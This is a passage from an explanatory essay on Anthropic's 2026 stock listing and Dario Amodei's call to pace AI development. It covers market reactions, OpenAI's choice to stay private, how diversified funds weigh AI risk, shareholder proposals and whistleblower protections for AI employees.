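Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return on days when the market return is zero. Researchers estimate both from months of earlier trading. If the abnormal return is much larger than the share's usual daily swings, they attribute it to the news.

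On 24 November, Anthropic fell 6.5% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 1.5%. With α at zero, the abnormal return is −5.0% if β is 1 and −3.5% if β is 2. Anthropic had been trading for less than a week, so nobody could say which value of β was right. There was no major safety announcement that day to explain either figure. The share price was moving by several per cent for other reasons, which could easily hide investors' reaction to an essay.

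The method doesn't work for the September essay because Anthropic was private and had no daily share price to compare with the market. Amazon and Google were listed and each owned a large stake in Anthropic, but a 5% fall in the value of a $100 billion stake is $5 billion, or 0.25% of the value of a $2 trillion company. Ordinary trading would hide a change that small.

The 17% gain on the first day of trading is also weak evidence of what investors thought of the pledge Amodei made that morning. It measures the rise from the offer price, which Anthropic and its banks chose, to the closing price, which the market set. Banks often price new shares a little low so that the sale succeeds, and far more buyers wanted these shares than the company could satisfy.

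Anthropic's shares had a market price on 30 November and rose 15.9%, but Amodei's essay that day contained more news than the delay to pretraining. He wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, and that Claude had made this much faster. Mynavi News reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Investors who bought Anthropic that day may have been betting that Claude would take business from software companies, and may have paid little attention to the delay.

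The first analysts to rate the shares sounded relaxed. Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush set price targets between $120 and $150, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket*, and Wedbush's stated concerns were competition and rising computing costs. By then Amodei's essay had been public for more than two months. Investors probably didn't penalize Anthropic heavily for talking about a slowdown. They may not have believed him, or may have expected any slowdown to apply to everyone. A long delay that visibly reduced revenue would test their patience much more.

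### OpenAI stays private

Altman had warned in July that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, Axios reported. Altman ruled out a 2026 listing on the day of Amodei's essay. He said OpenAI had a lot of safety work to do and that he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company", according to Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*. His argument implies that public shareholders would add pressure at a bad time. Some people wanted Anthropic to delay its listing too.

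He has a point about daily share prices. If OpenAI stops a training run, no stock price falls that afternoon, and the company doesn't have to explain a weak quarter to the public.

But OpenAI was still seeking investors. Bloomberg reported in late September that it wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The Paypers later reported a target valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money. In October, two sources told Reuters that OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments before Anthropic's listing. One of them said the company had told investors that its growth had sped up since it launched GPT-6 Astra, and that annualised revenue was $50 billion and on course to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI had already shelved the next version of that model when it made this pitch.

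Private investors therefore heard much the same story about growth as Anthropic's public investors. Private investors can also be more demanding, because a company negotiates with each large investor and can't easily replace one late in a round. While OpenAI stays private, Altman doesn't face a daily share price, but he depends on a few large investors. SoftBank's condition on OpenAI's restructuring put up to $20 billion at risk, and no ordinary buyer of listed shares could impose a similar condition.

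Commercial reasons could also explain the delay. A listing would have forced OpenAI to publish detailed accounts and to compete with Anthropic for the same investors within weeks. Technology shares fell in October, after Altman had announced the decision in September, which gave him another reason to keep to it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects the company to be ready to list in 2027. In the remarks Axios quoted, Altman didn't name any safety goal that OpenAI had to reach before listing. If he had, outsiders could check next year whether safety or the market had decided the date.

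Both chief executives called for caution and asked investors for tens of billions of dollars. Amodei accepted the pressure of a public share price in return for a very large reserve of cash, and his company had to disclose far more about its finances and risks. Altman has avoided that pressure for now, but outsiders know less about what he has promised his funders.

### Sincere, useful or aimed at rivals?

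Readers have long disagreed about why Amodei writes such warnings. When he published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January, Quartz thought it also read as "a positioning statement". In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the newsletter writer saanyaojha rejected the familiar charge that he was protecting his market position, and saw him as feeling obliged to describe what he thought was coming. After the September essay, Alberto found interpretations ranging from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a sincere proposal that was nowhere near enough.

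Another suspicion is that Amodei wants to hold back his competitors. In June, Anthropic suggested that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. The blogger manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, called it "pretty convenient" to want rivals to stop while billions of dollars were coming in, since that revenue would continue. A pause would help whoever was ahead when it began, but a long one would be dangerous for Anthropic, which has no advertising business like Google's to pay its computing bills.

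Some of Amodei's proposals are inconsistent with a plan to hold rivals back. The waiting period would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would affect the leading company first. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and developers to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have followed the rules. A company that wanted regulation to shield it would normally ask for a single national standard and protection from lawsuits. But these are only proposals, and the clauses Anthropic's lobbyists support once Congress is considering a bill will be better evidence of its motives.

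Marketing and sincerity are harder to separate because Amodei hopes that safety will be profitable. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose it, so that those companies will copy the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". If it works, Anthropic gains staff and customers by being careful, as he intends. Evidence that a warning helped the company commercially therefore doesn't show that the warning was insincere.

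Anthropic's sacrifices are better evidence of Amodei's sincerity than anything he writes, because the company would have little reason to keep making them after selling its shares if his warnings were mainly marketing. Dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run models, and the company says it used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic has not entirely kept its promise of "employee-like access" for evaluators. He adds that the company only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts its own interests.

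METR found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which supports Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up AI research. The increase is larger than the one in his driving comparison, since doubling a speed of 60 would give 120, well above the 90 he described. But the comparison was only an illustration, and most of the year METR looked at came before the September essay, so the finding can't yet show whether he has kept his promise to hold back.

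A similar measurement in late 2027 would be more informative. If Anthropic's development had doubled in speed again, Amodei could still say it might otherwise have quadrupled, and only people inside the company would know whether that was true. METR could check his claim if Anthropic showed it the original training schedules, the dates each new model began helping with research, and the safety results used to decide whether to resume pretraining in January.

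The clearest sign of sincerity would be if Anthropic extended a delay after a rival had released a better model and customers had begun to leave. Most of the co-founders' wealth is still in the company, and they can't sell their remaining shares for up to a year after the listing. A costly delay before November 2027 would therefore lower the value of shares they couldn't yet sell.

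## Shareholders and employees who ask for more caution

Some shareholders would welcome a costly delay. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, told the New York Times on the day Anthropic listed that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that every frontier developer should slow down (excerpted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). The couple had moved their stake, worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025, so they no longer stood to profit from it personally.

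In September, Anthropic's existing backers said a slower rollout would not hurt near-term earnings because demand for current models was so strong, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*. They were about to sell shares to the public, which gave them a strong incentive to sound unconcerned. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings* reported that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya instead expected a large discount on the shares if the safety warnings were true.

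### Why a fund that owns everything might prefer caution

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, roughly in proportion to each company's size. Large pension funds invest much of their money this way. If one company profits by endangering the others, such a fund gains on that holding but may lose on thousands of others.

Suppose a fund has $300 billion, including $6 billion (2%) in Anthropic. Releasing a model early would raise Anthropic's value by 10% but add a 1% chance of a cyberattack that cuts the value of the fund's other holdings by a quarter. These numbers are invented.

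- Gain on Anthropic: 10% × $6 billion = $600 million
- Average loss on the rest: 1% × 25% × $294 billion = $735 million

The fund should want Anthropic to wait. Someone who owned only Anthropic shares would want the release, because a 10% gain outweighs a 1% chance of an attack, even if the attack would make those shares worthless. The fund should favor the release only if the added chance of an attack is below about 0.8%. It should be more cautious if Anthropic's gain comes from customers leaving Google, since the fund owns Google too.

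The argument works best for disasters that markets survive, because if AI killed everyone, an investor who owned only Anthropic shares would lose as much as a diversified pension fund.

But faster AI could also benefit the rest of the portfolio. If an early release made other companies 1% more valuable, the fund would gain another $2.9 billion, far more than its average loss. Nobody can estimate either figure well, so a diversified investor who is optimistic about AI can use the same reasoning to ask for speed. One company's delay also protects the fund less if a rival releases a similar model the next week.

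Funds also disagree about whether they should press companies at all. In 2025, 17 Democratic state and city finance officials told BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, that funds that invest across the whole economy must be free to engage with the biggest companies. Cohen, Ma and colleagues (2025) wrote in *State Officials’ Letter to Asset Managers* that the top 100 companies make up more than 70% of the American market, so these holdings are "structurally inescapable" for many funds. The officials were responding to 26 finance officials from Republican states, who wanted asset managers to focus on financial returns and avoid "political advocacy", according to Minerva Analytics' *The Democrats Strike Back* (2025).

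In February 2025, under pressure from the Trump administration, BlackRock said it would not use its talks with executives to try to control companies. Brad Lander, then New York City's comptroller, called this "an abdication of financial duty" and urged three city pension funds to reconsider BlackRock's contracts, as Newsmax's *NYC Comptroller's BlackRock Clash to Test Mamdani* (2025) reported. He was concerned about climate change, which he described as a "systemic risk" to the funds' value, according to SAN's *NYC moves to drop major asset managers in climate-driven pension fund shakeup*. BlackRock replied that he was politicising pensions.

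### Two calls to delay Anthropic's listing

In a letter to Amodei dated 14 October 2026, Lander's successor, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to postpone its listing until it had dealt with the concerns about safety, governance and pace that it had itself raised. Levine argued that if Amodei thought prudence was needed at the frontier of AI, he should also be prudent about when to sell shares.

The city's pension funds had about $330 billion in assets but only $7 million of exposure to Anthropic, through private equity, according to Daily Sabah. Levine's office said the funds would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined the Russell 3000, an index of large and small American companies that the city tracks.

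Indexes such as the Russell 3000 generally count only shares available for public trading. If that meant just the $81.3 billion Anthropic sold in its offering, BlackRock would have to buy roughly $49 million of stock for the city's funds. If $1 trillion of Anthropic's shares eventually counted, the holding would be about $600 million, or less than 0.2% of the funds' assets. These rough estimates assume that all of the $42.3 billion in index investments BlackRock managed for the city in late 2025 follows the Russell 3000, and that the companies in the index are worth $70 trillion.

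Anthropic opened talks with Levine within days, according to Teleborsa's *Anthropic dialoga con Comptroller di New York dopo la lettera su sospensione* (2026). Levine said in an interview that a catastrophic incident after the listing would be disastrous for the shares, and that it was better to take a little more time. This is an ordinary shareholder's worry about one stock. The diversified-owner argument would have given him a reason to ask Anthropic to delay its models. Delaying the listing would have left the funds just as exposed to an AI disaster through their other holdings.

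The talks produced no publicly known concession, and Anthropic listed five weeks after the letter. Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* reported that Levine had repeated his warnings in early November. It also noted that the prospectus allowed for slowing or stopping development if the risks exceeded the safeguards. This provision met part of his concern but left the decision with Anthropic.

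Levine had little to bargain with, because investors wanted far more shares than Anthropic was selling and the city's index funds would have to buy whatever he thought. In May he had joined New York State's comptroller and the head of California's largest public pension fund in objecting to SpaceX's governance plans, and SpaceX listed the following month. Together the three managed more than $1 trillion, according to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026).

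A month before Levine's letter, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, called for an investigation of Anthropic and a halt to its listing, according to Perfil's *David Sacks exige investigar a Anthropic y frenar su salida a bolsa* (2026). But he did not share Levine's fears, calling the alarm about AI "a panic" and opposing a general pause because China would race ahead. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reported Sacks as saying that if Amodei believed frontier AI would end humanity, he should explain how to make it safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it".

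Sacks had accused Anthropic a year earlier of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that favoured it, according to Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. His demand therefore looks more like a challenge to Amodei, to act on his warnings or withdraw them, than a request for caution. Levine and Sacks had both noticed that Anthropic was selling shares in something it called dangerous. Levine took the danger seriously, but Sacks saw the sale as a reason to doubt it.

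### What shareholder proposals can do

Shareholders of a listed company can also put a request to a vote at its annual meeting. Under the SEC's rule 14a-8, an investor qualifies by holding $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. Someone who bought $25,000 of stock in Anthropic's offering, or about 300 shares, could first submit a proposal in November 2027. Most proposals are only requests, which directors can ignore even if they pass.

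Shareholders who file proposals about AI have mostly asked for reports or more oversight, not slower development. In 2024, requests for reports on AI-generated misinformation received roughly a sixth of the votes at both Meta and Alphabet. That December, a request for Microsoft to report on the data used to train AI received just over a third. The labour federation AFL-CIO asked Amazon for a board committee on AI and human rights, and its proposal received about a tenth of the votes. In 2025, shareholders of Amazon and Meta rejected proposals about the oversight of AI training data.

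The totals at Meta and Alphabet understate support among outside shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes. If he voted against the misinformation proposal, the sixth of all votes that favored it made up at least 43% of the votes cast by everyone else. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about 52% of Alphabet's votes, and the same calculation there gives at least 35%, close to the Microsoft result.

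Companies can now keep shareholder proposals off the ballot more easily. In February 2025 the SEC's staff withdrew guidance that had favoured proposals on broad social issues. Shareholders generally have to show that an issue is significant for the particular company. Those at Meta or Microsoft should be able to show this easily for AI, but companies can still argue that a proposal interferes with ordinary business.

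A company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal used to ask the SEC's staff whether they would object. In November 2025 the staff said they would not judge most of these requests during the proxy season ending in September 2026. A company only had to notify them, and could get a letter of no objection by stating that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. A shareholder who disagreed had to sue, which few small investors would do over a non-binding vote.

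The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has also suggested that Delaware law may not give shareholders the right to make non-binding proposals. If courts agreed, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could exclude nearly all shareholder proposals, because all three are incorporated in Delaware.

### Meta and the child safety proposals

For several years, investors led by the advocacy group Proxy Impact asked Meta to set targets for protecting children on its platforms and report on its progress. Meta's board opposed the request, saying the company already invested heavily in safety. The proposal failed in 2024, although Proxy Impact estimated that more than half of the votes outside management's control supported it.

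Zuckerberg's votes made that result almost certain. Outside shareholders have 39% of all votes, so a proposal he opposes would fail even if they all voted for it. If every shareholder voted and 60% of the outside votes favoured the proposal, it would get about 23% of all votes (60% of 39%) and lose by more than three to one.

Meta's August 2026 settlement over children's safety could cost up to $18 billion, according to The Straits Times. Shareholders other than Zuckerberg own about 86% of the company, so they would bear roughly $15.5 billion of that maximum, even though many of them had voted unsuccessfully for more caution.

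The settlement doesn't prove that the proposal would have saved this money, since Meta could have published targets and missed them. But the activists had correctly identified a large financial risk years earlier, and a report would have cost very little. Shareholders could not impose a financial cost on Meta by voting, as lawsuits and regulators could.

### A resignation and an open letter

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI rules out IPO this year*, he wrote on social media that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that AI's own developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before 2030.

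His post got a lot of attention, and some colleagues publicly supported him. Worries about AI "went mainstream", according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. The Pentagon's Emil Michael rejected the claim that AI could kill everyone. Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf* reported that Amodei told CBS News he had given the same warnings, but that it was not time to panic and shut everything down.

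Amodei published his call for pacing within days of the resignation. Coxon may have influenced the timing of the call, but Amodei had other reasons, including the attack on Hugging Face. The resignation didn't delay Anthropic's listing. The company had moved the listing from October to November, but a source told the Wall Street Journal that the company chose the new date before the public argument began, and its advisers wanted to show investors third-quarter results.

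Employees also asked for a slower pace in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A joint letter is harder to dismiss as one person's view, and its signatories can stay in their jobs and keep arguing. But signing a letter puts far less pressure on a company than the threat of mass departure that brought Altman back in 2023. No company is publicly known to have delayed a model because of the letter, and most of the year's pauses followed security incidents.

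### What the law protects

American employers can generally fire employees for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and the constitutional right to free speech doesn't restrict private companies. An employee who criticises an AI developer in public therefore has less protection than one who reports a danger to the right official.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and regularly update the board on reports.

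The protection covers only employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. If an Anthropic tester told the attorney general that a model could help attackers cause mass deaths, the company could not lawfully punish her for it. If she posted the test results online, this law would not protect her, and she might have broken her confidentiality agreement. A colleague in sales who gave the attorney general the same warning might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking but not of every danger.

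Securities law helps whistleblowers when a company may have misled investors. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report possible violations to the SEC, and in a large case they can receive 10% to 30% of what the agency collects. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if they tell only a supervisor. Anthropic's staff gained the Sarbanes-Oxley protection when the company went public, so a tester who thinks the company is hiding a model's failures from investors now has more legal protection when reporting it internally.

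Signing an open letter is riskier. Federal labour law protects most employees who act together over pay or working conditions, but it excludes supervisors and may not cover a letter about danger to the public.
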